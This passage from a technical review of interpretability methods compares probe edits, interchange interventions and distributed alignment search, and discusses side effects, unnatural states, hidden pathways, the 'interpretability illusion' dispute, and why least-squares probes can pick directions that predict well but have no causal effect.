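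Her prediction could not have failed, because she accepts an action as an intervention on B alone only if A keeps its distribution, which is what she predicted. She could have defended her view in the same way if B caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular reading, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the data collected without interventions. They also prove that every rule for matching actions to interventions that meets four desirable requirements is circular in this way, so a non-circular rule must give up at least one of them. They analyze five such rules.

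This argument concerns causal models of any system, but it also applies to probe edits. Suppose an edit makes the probe output "plural" and the verb stays "is". The experimenter can conclude that the network doesn't use number at this site, or that the edit didn't really change number. The second conclusion may be correct, as it was for the b probe. But an experimenter who counts an edit as changing number only when the verb changes can never find that the network doesn't use number at this site.

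Jørgensen and colleagues observe that successful sciences avoid this with restrictions, often unstated, on what counts as a given intervention. For a probe edit, the experimenter can set the probe, the edit size and how much other properties may change before looking at the outputs. A whole-state swap is harder to reinterpret, because it can be described without referring to the result, as in "copy the state at layer 5 from a sentence with a plural subject".

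During training, DAS is close to Sofia's procedure because it adjusts the directions until the outputs match the causal model's predictions. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues describes the extreme case, in which an unrestricted map can make any algorithm fit. But once the rotation is frozen, tests on new pairs can show that these directions don't carry the variable.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

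Even when an explanation passes a test it could have failed, other explanations may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true, or it can check separately for each case where one input is true and the other is false.

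One study tested two candidate algorithms against every group of neurons that might carry an intermediate variable. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, each in several places in the network. The study also found many smaller parts of the network that compute XOR on their own without error, and each part allowed several consistent interpretations of its neurons.

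Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that two different explanations can both hold if they answer different questions or work at different levels of detail. They therefore compared explanations that answer the same question at the same level of detail, and counted two as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, perfect IIA doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

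It is less clear how far this extends to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, which give 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Many hypotheses can pass so few tests, just as half of all directions in the two-number network did when there were only two sentences. Richer inputs can rule out more hypotheses. But nobody can check every alternative in a large network, so a high IIA supports the claim that the network contains *a* variable with the predicted behavior, not that this is the only correct account.

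Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same evidence depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict or control behavior, which several explanations can do equally well. They also discuss stricter criteria for those who think understanding requires a single explanation. Joshi and colleagues take a middle position, asking researchers to state which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence and what further data would narrow the set. For instance, if a swap identifies only a subspace, the result doesn't justify giving meanings to individual directions within it.

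### Matching claims to Pearl's hierarchy

Joshi and colleagues base their argument on a hierarchy of causal questions developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level is about association, such as whether a state predicts the subject's number. The middle level is about interventions, such as whether changing the state changes the verb on average. The highest level is about counterfactuals in a particular case, such as whether the network would have answered "are" in this run if the state had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't establish claims at a higher level.

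They place probing at the lowest level and swaps, edits and ablations in the middle. DAS also belongs in the middle, because it tests a regularity over many pairs of inputs. They say a counterfactual requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed in the individual case. They argue that ordinary activation patching lacks such a model, so most "counterfactual" claims in the field are claims about interventions.

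Geiger and colleagues give reasons to doubt part of this. They treat a network as a deterministic causal model whose functions are all known, so an experimenter who reruns one sentence with one altered state doesn't need to infer anything hidden. The result is what the network would have output in that run. The difficulty returns when the counterfactual concerns a property, as in "if the network had represented the subject as plural", because many different states could fit that description. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when activation patching gives the same answer as a counterfactual.

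Under the hierarchy, a claim about an intervention needs evidence from an intervention. The circularity argument complicates this requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues add that such evidence can refute a causal model only after people agree on which action carries out which intervention. Without that agreement, an experiment can be at the right level of the hierarchy and still fail to test the claim.

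In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Language models classified 186 claims, and people checked 43 of them against the original papers. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as claims of uniqueness. In a typical case, a paper described a patching result by saying that a component "encodes" something.

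These percentages measure how claims are worded, not the share of findings that are wrong. They also depend on a debatable rule that places "encodes" and "represents" at the counterfactual level. Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues say that intervening on the right direction would be enough to move from "decodable" to "used by the model". A more precise description avoids the dispute. "Swapping the state at layer 5 changed the verb in 80% of these sentence pairs" specifies the intervention and its scope, whereas "layer 5 encodes number" could mean any of the five claims in the table.

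## Checking for side effects and unnatural states

An intervention shows that a network uses the subject's number only if it changes number and nothing else that affects the verb. The later layers must also process the altered state as they would a naturally occurring one. The size of the effect doesn't show whether either condition holds, so an experimenter has to check each separately.

A probe edit can break the first condition without the probe's output revealing it. In the network with states (a, b, c), the later layers compute the log odds of "are" over "is" as 4a + 2c, where c encodes tense. If number and tense are correlated in the training sentences, a probe for number may learn the direction (1, 0, 1). Reflecting the singular state (−1, −2, −1) along this direction gives (1, −2, 1), which raises the log odds by 12. Tense contributes 4 of this, but the probe still outputs "plural",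 as intended.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues look for such side effects with *validation probes*, which they train separately from the probe that guides the edit. One validation probe predicts the target property, and others predict properties that should stay the same. *Completeness* measures how fully an edit changes the target property, and *selectivity* measures how little it changes the others.

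For a property with two values, such as number, completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to the target value after the edit. For selectivity, let q be the probability that a validation probe gives to one value of another property before the edit, and q′ the probability afterwards:

selectivity = 1 − |q′ − q| / max(q, 1 − q)

The denominator is the largest change that could have occurred. If an edit aimed at number lowers a tense probe's probability of "past" from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. Both scores are averages over many sentences. Their harmonic mean is the edit's *reliability*:

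reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit that leaves the state alone has perfect selectivity, but its completeness is close to zero, and so is its reliability.

### Six kinds of edit in BERT

Canby and colleagues tested these measures on Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The property to preserve was the grammatical number of "keys", which should not affect the verb. They edited BERT's state at the hidden verb.

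Only about 17% of the sentences had a second noun in that position. In the test data, this noun was plural in about one in seven sentences with a singular subject, but in more than one in four with a plural subject. A probe for the subject's number can therefore learn to rely partly on the other noun. Canby and colleagues removed this correlation from the validation probes' data, but left it in the data for the probes that guide the edits because experimenters often can't remove it.

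The table gives results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength. The three gradient methods follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe, and the other three are linear.

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient, one step | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gradient, many steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, several attacks combined | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
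| Deletion by repeated probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Deletion by adversarial training | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep did best here, but the gradient methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in those layers. Stronger edits generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. AlterRep was most reliable at α = 0.1, which leaves the edited components at a tenth of their original size, whereas the earlier experiments on relative clauses used α = 4.

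Deletion may have scored badly partly because the validation probes were never trained on states without grammatical number. Every English subject in the training data is singular or plural. Canby and colleagues therefore question whether deleting number produces a meaningful state.

They also checked the scores against BERT's behavior. Before any edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.6% of sentences. After AlterRep edits at most strengths, it almost always preferred the wrong one. The gradient edits did as much damage only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from the last layer, where the state at the hidden verb directly determines BERT's answer. A probe for the subject's number may simply detect BERT's choice of verb form in that layer.

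A larger problem is that the edits are themselves evaluated with probes. In the two-number network, an edit that changes only b leaves the verb as it was, but a validation probe that reads b gives this edit a completeness close to 1. Training the two probes on separate sentences doesn't prevent this, because both may rely on b, where the classes are further apart. Selectivity also covers only the properties the experimenter thought to test, and in this experiment there was just one.

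### Measuring side effects in the output

An experimenter can check an interchange intervention for side effects by looking at the network's answers. RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues (2024), has one score for changing a target attribute and another for leaving other attributes alone. Canby and colleagues describe RAVEL as broadly analogous to their own framework.

One of RAVEL's tasks concerns the language spoken in a city. Suppose the base input is about Paris and the source input is about Tokyo. If swapping the language works, the network should answer "Japanese" when asked about the language and still answer "Europe" when asked about the continent. Both scores are needed because swapping everything the network encodes about the city may pass the first test but fail the second, while a swap with no effect passes only the second.

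Scores from probes and scores from outputs can miss different faults:

| What the intervention did | Scores from validation probes | Scores from the output |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a copy of the property that the network ignores | Can report success | Report failure |
| Changed the property, but later layers restored it from another position | Report success | Report failure |
| Changed tense as well, but no test question depends on tense | Reveal the change if one probe reads tense | Miss it |
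| Changed a property that nobody listed | Miss it | Reveal it only if it alters a tested answer |

The second row shows why an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If a validation probe at the edited site shows that the edit worked there, the answer probably stayed the same because of the later layers.

Neither approach covers general damage to the network's text. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) measured this damage by comparing how often an intervention succeeded with how coherent the output remained. Interventions through probes, sparse autoencoders and two methods that translate intermediate states into predicted words often made the text less coherent, and changing the prompt worked better. Measuring coherence doesn't require a list of properties to check, but it can miss specific errors, such as the wrong tense in an otherwise coherent sentence.

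### States that no input produces

An intervention can change only the intended property and still create a state that the network never computes on real inputs. A probe edit may move the state too far. A subspace swap gives each component a value from a real input, but the combination may be new. In the two-number network, for example, swapping *a* produces (1, −2), which neither sentence gives.

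Even swapping the whole state at one position can create an unnatural combination of states. Suppose an experimenter copies the state at "near" from "The authors near the senators" into the run on "The author near the senators". The state at "near" may now encode a plural subject while the state at "author" still encodes a singular one. Each state comes from a real run, but no single sentence produces both, and the later layers attend to both.

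Swapping every position of a layer avoids creating an unnatural state, but it only reproduces the source run. Any swap that combines information from two runs risks creating one.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to avoid unnatural states. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the center.

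They prove that swaps of individual activations always produce natural states only if every value of each activation can occur with every combination of values of the others. If the natural states form a convex region, that region must be a box with its sides parallel to the axes. The same requirement applies when the state is rotated, as in DAS, but the box must then line up with the rotated axes.

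They then measured the problem in language models with the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that one collection of states has to move to match another. As a baseline, they compared natural states with other natural states. Three kinds of intervention exceeded it:

- adding the difference between two groups' average states, in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters;
- replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them, in the same model;
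- swapping directions from Boundless DAS, in the experiment on Alpaca and prices.

Grant and colleagues stress that this does not invalidate the methods, because a distance says nothing about how the later layers respond.

### When an unnatural state matters

A departure from the natural states leaves many claims intact if it doesn't change what later layers compute. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, adding a change v for which Wv = 0 doesn't affect the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. The set of such changes is the *null space* of W. In the two-number network, every change in b is in the null space, so the later layers compute the same output for (1, −2) as for the real plural state (1, 2).

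Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any later computation, linear or not. For example, if only a component's sign matters, changing its size without changing its sign is harmless. But whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the final answer may still alter an intermediate layer that the claim is about.

Their example of a harmful departure is a small network that sorts states into classes A and B. Its next layer has three units:

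u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the sum of the three is positive, and B otherwise. An experimenter tries to change the answer from B to A by adding the difference between the two classes' average states, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
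| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits produce the intended answer, but the first works only through u₃. Because u₃ is zero for every natural state, no input triggers this response. Grant and colleagues call this a *hidden pathway*. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the first edit had reproduced what makes a state an A.

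The same edit can also cause problems that appear only in some contexts. They extend the network with a third class, C, and an extra activation that depends on the context. The first edited state is classified as C once this activation exceeds 0.75, but with the same weights, no natural state is classified as C below 1.25. Tests that keep the activation below 0.75 would not detect this difference. They therefore recommend repeating an intervention in different contexts and reporting how far it moves states from the natural ones, excluding changes in the null space.

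Projecting the first edited state onto the line between the two natural A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and removes the effect. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the edit relied on an unnatural state. However, that point is the average of the two A states, and the network classifies it as B, so lying between natural states is not enough to make a state natural.

They also suggest a practical test. The experimenter finds the natural states closest to the altered one and estimates the surface on which they lie. The departure is the part of the altered state that lies off this surface. If adding it to many other natural states never changes the output, it is probably harmless. They describe the test as an approximation that can miss effects that occur only in certain contexts.

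### Training swaps to stay close to real states

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to add a penalty to the training of DAS. If a swap should turn a past-tense singular state into a past-tense plural one, the altered state should resemble those of real past-tense plural sentences. Let h′ be the altered state and h* the average of such real states. The new loss is

loss = DAS loss + ε × [½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*)]

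where ε sets the strength of the penalty and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the experiment on Alpaca, small values of ε brought the altered states closer to natural ones while interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed about the same. Few of the existing prompts had the required combinations of values, so they generated additional ones.

They also tried a version that applies the penalty only to the swapped directions and drops the original DAS loss. On artificial states with ten classes, the earth mover's distance along these directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA rose slightly from 99.7% to 99.9%. Directions trained this way also worked better on groups of classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, the distance from natural states accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes. This suggests that staying close to natural states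 makes directions more general, although the task was very simple.

The penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't remove it, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. The average h* can be unnatural, as in the A and B network. Computing h* also requires real inputs with the right combination of values. No such inputs exist for Othello boards that legal play cannot reach, yet editing those boards gave some of the clearest evidence that a network uses a representation.

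### A learned direction through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that subspace swaps can systematically find hidden pathways, and that DAS may select them because it rewards any direction that changes the output as desired. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It computes three activations, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x.

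The first activation varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it, so it is *disconnected*. The second could change the output, but it is zero for every input, so it is *dormant*. Only the third carries x to the output.

Let the base be x = 1, with the state (1, 0, 1), and the source x = 5, with the state (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping h₁ has no effect because the output ignores it, and swapping h₂ has none because both values are zero. But swapping along d = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines these two, also works:

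- The base has a component of 1/√2 along d, and the source has 5/√2.
- The swap adds the difference, 4/√2, times d, which is (2, 2, 0).
- The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The two inputs differ only in h₁, while the effect on the output comes entirely from h₂. DAS must use an orthogonal matrix, so it cannot read one direction and write to a perpendicular one, but it can still read h₁ and change h₂ through a single direction that mixes them. If d makes an angle θ with the disconnected direction, h₂ changes by 4 cos θ sin θ. This change is largest at 45 degrees, where the two components of d have equal length.

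Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In one example, a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model completes with "Mary". An earlier analysis had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 provide the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that position to select the other name.

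The MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, lies between these heads. It turns the 768 numbers of a state into 3,072 hidden activations, then multiplies these by a matrix to get 768 numbers, which it adds to the state. The matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes to the hidden activations within it cannot affect the MLP's output. The earlier analysis had found no significant role for this MLP in the task.

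They used DAS to find one direction in its hidden activations and another in the whole state after layer 8, both at the last position. Each test pair differed only in the order of the first two names, and a successful swap should make the model prefer the repeated name. The table shows how much each swap reduced the log odds of the correct name over the repeated one. At 100%, the model on average prefers neither name, and above 100% it prefers the repeated one.

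| What they swapped | Reduction in log odds | Answers changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

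Swapping everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, but swapping one direction removed almost half of the model's preference for it. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction in the null space. The direction's two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split that the small example predicts.

For the whole state, they counted a part as disconnected if it doesn't affect the three main heads that use the position information. Removing that part made little difference, so they recommend running DAS on the whole state. Every earlier component adds its output to that state, so no information at that position can bypass the swap.

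Overfitting does not explain the result in the MLP, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording. A direction can therefore pass a test on new inputs and still depend on a dormant pathway. Learning 100 directions instead of one made the problem worse, increasing the effect in the MLP to 62%.

In the most telling control, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the hidden activations of an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the output of the trained MLP. The effect was even larger than with the trained MLP's own activations. The direction therefore depends mostly on the MLP's position between the two groups of heads, and much less on what the MLP has learned.

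They found a similar pattern in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, when they tried to change facts the model recalled, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Swapping activations along learned directions in the MLPs often changed the answer, but swapping all of an MLP's hidden activations had a negligible effect on the log odds.

### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues call such directions an *interpretability illusion*. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider these directions facts about how the network represents information, which a method should be able to discover. They argue that natural states vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. Removing that part may weaken a good direction too.

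They illustrate this with the network that copies x. The output depends only on the state's component along (0, 2, 1). Projecting the correct direction, (0, 0, 1), onto this line gives (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shorter vector in the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the correct direction.

This result depends on leaving the vector at its shorter length. A swap along a direction uses a vector of length 1, and Makelov and colleagues rescaled theirs to that length. With rescaling, the swap gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the correct direction passes. This weakens Wu and colleagues' objection, although they expect rescaling to strengthen it. But (1, 1, 0) now passes too, because the part of it that affects the output also lies along (0, 2, 1). The test cannot separate the two directions in a network with a single output number. In GPT-2,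 the MLP's output has 768 numbers, which gives the test much more information.

Checking for unnatural states doesn't settle the question in the small network either. Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, since h₁ and h₃ are always equal. This state and (3, 2, 1) both differ from the source state only in ways that don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that after a rotation of the three activations, the supposedly illusory direction takes the role of the correct one. For GPT-2, they reply that such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components, which researchers have found to have different functions.

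The two groups also disagree about whether the effect in GPT-2 is large enough to matter. Wu and colleagues judge it by the share of changed answers, which was at most 4.2% in the MLPs, although the model gets 91.6% of the examples right. Because the study of Alpaca reached about 85% even on unfamiliar prompts, Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer log odds, because several components usually share a task and one alone may be unable to change the answer. By that measure, an effect of 46.7% from a single component is substantial. Their experiment on facts is also harder to dismiss as a failed search, because the directions learned in it did change answers.

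Researchers still disagree about how to interpret a direction that has more effect than the whole component. The MLP may play no part in the task, and the swap may create a pathway that the model never uses. Or the MLP may contain two pathways that normally cancel, and the swap may disturb only one of them. The measurements fit both descriptions. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that when the change in the state is small, the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. By that approximation, the rest of the MLP's hidden activations would have an effect of about −55%, because the direction's effect is 47% and the whole MLP's is −8%.

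Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely because they argue that such a direction should exist in almost every MLP that lies between two components that exchange information. The control with random weights supports them. If DAS finds an equally effective direction in an MLP that has learned nothing, finding one in the trained MLP is not evidence that training put it there. But Wu and colleagues are still right that a direction with a disconnected part is not necessarily spurious. An experimenter who finds a direction inside an MLP should therefore swap all of the MLP's hidden activations and repeat the search with random weights before claiming that the MLP represents the property.

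## Finding out why two interventions disagree

If a probe edit and an interchange intervention at the same site disagree, the reason could be the direction, the origin of the new value or the size of the change. To find out which, the experimenter has to run experiments that lie between the two and change one thing at a time:

1. Check that the procedure can change an output. Copying a state back into its own run should change nothing, and replacing the states at every position of a layer should reproduce the source run's output. A full replacement that changes nothing points to code that never passes the altered states on.
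2. Keep the direction and change the origin of the value. For a probe's direction, this means writing the component from a source run instead of a value that fits the target label.
3. Keep the source's value and change the direction. The experimenter swaps along the probe's direction, the DAS direction and random directions, with the same pairs each time, as Arora and colleagues do in *CausalGym*. A whole-state swap on these pairs shows whether there is any effect to find.
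4. Match the sizes of the changes, or their side effects.
5. Repeat the comparison at other layers and positions.
6. Repeat it on pairs that played no part in training the probe, training DAS or choosing the settings.

The table shows steps 2 and 3 applied to the singular sentence in the two-number network, where the states are (−1, −2) and (1, 2) and the log odds are 4a. The label edit moves the component to 0.1, just across the class boundary.

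| Direction | Value from the label "plural" | Value from the plural sentence |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 4.4 | 8 |

Both values work along (1, 0) and neither has any effect along (0, 1), so the direction explains the disagreement. If the network's later layers computed 4a − 2, the value would explain it instead. The label edit along (1, 0) would then give log odds of −1.6 and leave the verb at "is", while the source's value would give log odds of 2 and change the verb to "are".

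The check in step 1 should also cover the kind of edit under test. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct a language model's answers to medical questions by adding vectors to its states. On questions the model usually gets right, a probe identified wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common class. Liu tried 29 ways of adding vectors, and none clearly improved the model's answers. Steering did change how often the model refused requests, so faulty code is an unlikely explanation.

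Even so, two of Liu's interventions gave conflicting results. Erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions raised it by 0.3. Liu found that the direction mostly coincides with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers. Erasing it may therefore have lowered accuracy by damaging the model's ability to answer medical questions, which would not show that the model uses this particular signal.

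An apparent success needs checking too. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes edits meant to control which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. One setting got an automatic score of 0.28, which looked like some success, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

### A birth-year probe that predicts well and changes nothing

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) provide the clearest example of step 3 in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They ran Llama-2-7B on 8,000 prompts, each a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit was the decade. They computed an expected decade between 0 and 9 from the probabilities of the ten digits. They also recorded the state at the last token of the name in layer 8, where interventions worked best.

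They compared three directions in this state of 4,096 activations. One came from an ordinary least squares (OLS) probe, which minimizes the squared error in predicting birth year. Another came from a ridge probe, which minimizes the same error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. DAS learned the third from the results of swaps.

Every direction got the same test. If the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s, a swap along the right direction should move the expected decade from about 2 toward 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the source's decade.

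| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Intervention loss | Variance of states along it | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The OLS probe predicted birth year best, but editing along its direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The other two directions roughly halved the loss. They reduced the typical error (the square root of the loss) from 3.7 decades to 2.7 and 2.5, so even the best direction gave only partial control.

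The value always came from a source run, so its origin cannot explain the difference. But states vary so little along the OLS direction that a typical swap moved them about a twentieth as far as a swap along the DAS direction. The experiment therefore shows that the differences real names produce along the OLS direction don't affect the decade, though a larger change might.

Components that have no effect individually might still have one in combination. To look for such a combination, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS within the 100 components with the largest weights in the OLS probe, and found no direction that changed the output. These components account for only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight, so the search was far from complete.

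### Why least squares favors directions that barely vary

The reason for the OLS probe's failure lies in how it sets its weights. Emneby and colleagues describe the states by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose values are uncorrelated across the data. The probe's loss then splits into a separate problem for each component. Let z_j be the component's value for person j and f_j the person's birth year, both as deviations from their averages. The best weight w minimizes

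Σ (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ z_j(w z_j − f_j) + λw = 0. Solving for w and dividing the top and bottom by the number of people, n, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Here the covariance is between the component and birth year, and the variance is the component's. Setting λ = 0 gives OLS.

In a finite sample, a component unrelated to birth year has a small covariance with it by chance, typically of size σ_z σ_f / √n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and of birth year. OLS divides this covariance by σ_z², so the weight is about σ_f / (σ_z √n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero.

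For illustration, take n = 8,000, σ_f = 1 and two components, only one of which is related to birth year:

| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance with birth year | OLS weight | Ridge weight (λ = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

OLS gives the unrelated component more than four times the weight of the related one. The ridge penalty adds λ/n = 1.25 to both variances, which barely changes the related component's weight but reduces the unrelated component's weight to almost zero. This kind of error can occur many times in a state with 4,096 components. In Llama, 3,976 components had covariances with birth year within three standard errors of zero.

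As λ grows, the penalty makes the weights proportional to the components' covariances with birth year, so a component that varies widely but is unrelated to birth year still gets almost no weight. The ridge direction in the table has a variance of 3.8, while the state's largest component has a variance of 25,570.

Emneby and colleagues trained about a dozen ridge probes with different values of the penalty λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. This choice partly explains why its direction is similar to the DAS direction, although all the candidate directions came from the birth-year labels. They also trained and tested on the same prompts, so the losses in the table may be somewhat too low.

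On a separate set of test prompts, the OLS probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In this case, an ordinary test on new names would have exposed the problem.

### An unused direction that also predicts new data

In a smaller experiment by Emneby and colleagues, testing on new data would not have helped. They used a transformer with four layers and 64 activations per state, which other researchers had trained on symbols from a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states, three in this case, and produces a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can best predict the next one by tracking how probable each hidden state is. These probabilities are the observer's *belief* and can be computed exactly for any sequence.

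Emneby and colleagues trained probes to predict the belief from the network's state at its final stage. They then edited the state so that the probe's output matched a chosen belief, and compared the network's prediction of the next symbol with the correct prediction for that belief. This was a probe edit with a target value, whereas the values in the Llama test came from source runs.

The OLS probe's prediction error was about 40 times smaller than the ridge probe's, but its intervention loss was about 110 times larger. The larger of the two angles between the probe's plane and the plane that DAS found was 89.8 degrees for OLS and 28.9 degrees for ridge.

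The data contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so chance covariance can't explain this failure. OLS still put 91.5% of its squared weight on one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Emneby and colleagues don't explain why this component carries information about the belief. Variation that small may be little more than rounding error that depends on the input.

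On held-out sequences, the OLS probe still predicted the belief about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, but edits made with the OLS probe still had no effect. Predictive accuracy on new data therefore can't replace an intervention when choosing the ridge penalty.

The formula explains why OLS probes can go wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that ridge probes find the directions a network uses. The evidence that they do comes from one language model and one toy network. The formula also applies only to regression, whereas most probes are classifiers.

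### Directions for reading and directions for writing

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for properties with two values. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using the directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average states of the two classes, Σ describes how states vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. The direction takes full account of the variation within classes when λ is small, and points along Δμ when λ is very large. Ridge regression on a two-valued label also approaches the direction of Δμ as λ grows, because the covariance between the states and the label is proportional to Δμ.

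They used each direction both as a probe and for steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the state. A direction could appear better at steering just because it disturbs the model more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. This is one way to carry out step 4, although directions matched this way may still disturb the model by different amounts on the task.

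Probes worked best with λ close to the average variance within a class. They then ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for Δμ. Steering worked best with λ 10 to 316 times as large. Steering with the best probe direction had 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with Δμ for truthfulness, but 99 to 111% for sentiment. The best steering directions were closer to Δμ than the best probe directions were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. This also held when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering.

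The two-number network shows why the best direction for reading a property can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose a is now −1 or 1 plus some random disturbance, and b is the same disturbance alone. The best probe computes a − b, because the subtraction removes the disturbance. But changing the subject from singular to plural changes only a. If the later layers compute 4a, a step of length 2 along (1, 0) raises the log odds by 8. A step of the same length along the probe's direction, (1, −1), raises them by only 5.7, because part of the step changes b, which doesn't affect the output.

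Such cases can't be diagnosed from the angle between two directions without running the network. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) shows why. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, two directions 83 degrees apart each distinguished questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the country "Norlandia", almost perfectly. Neither was close to the direction that made the model decline to answer, and adding one of them made the model invent answers more often.

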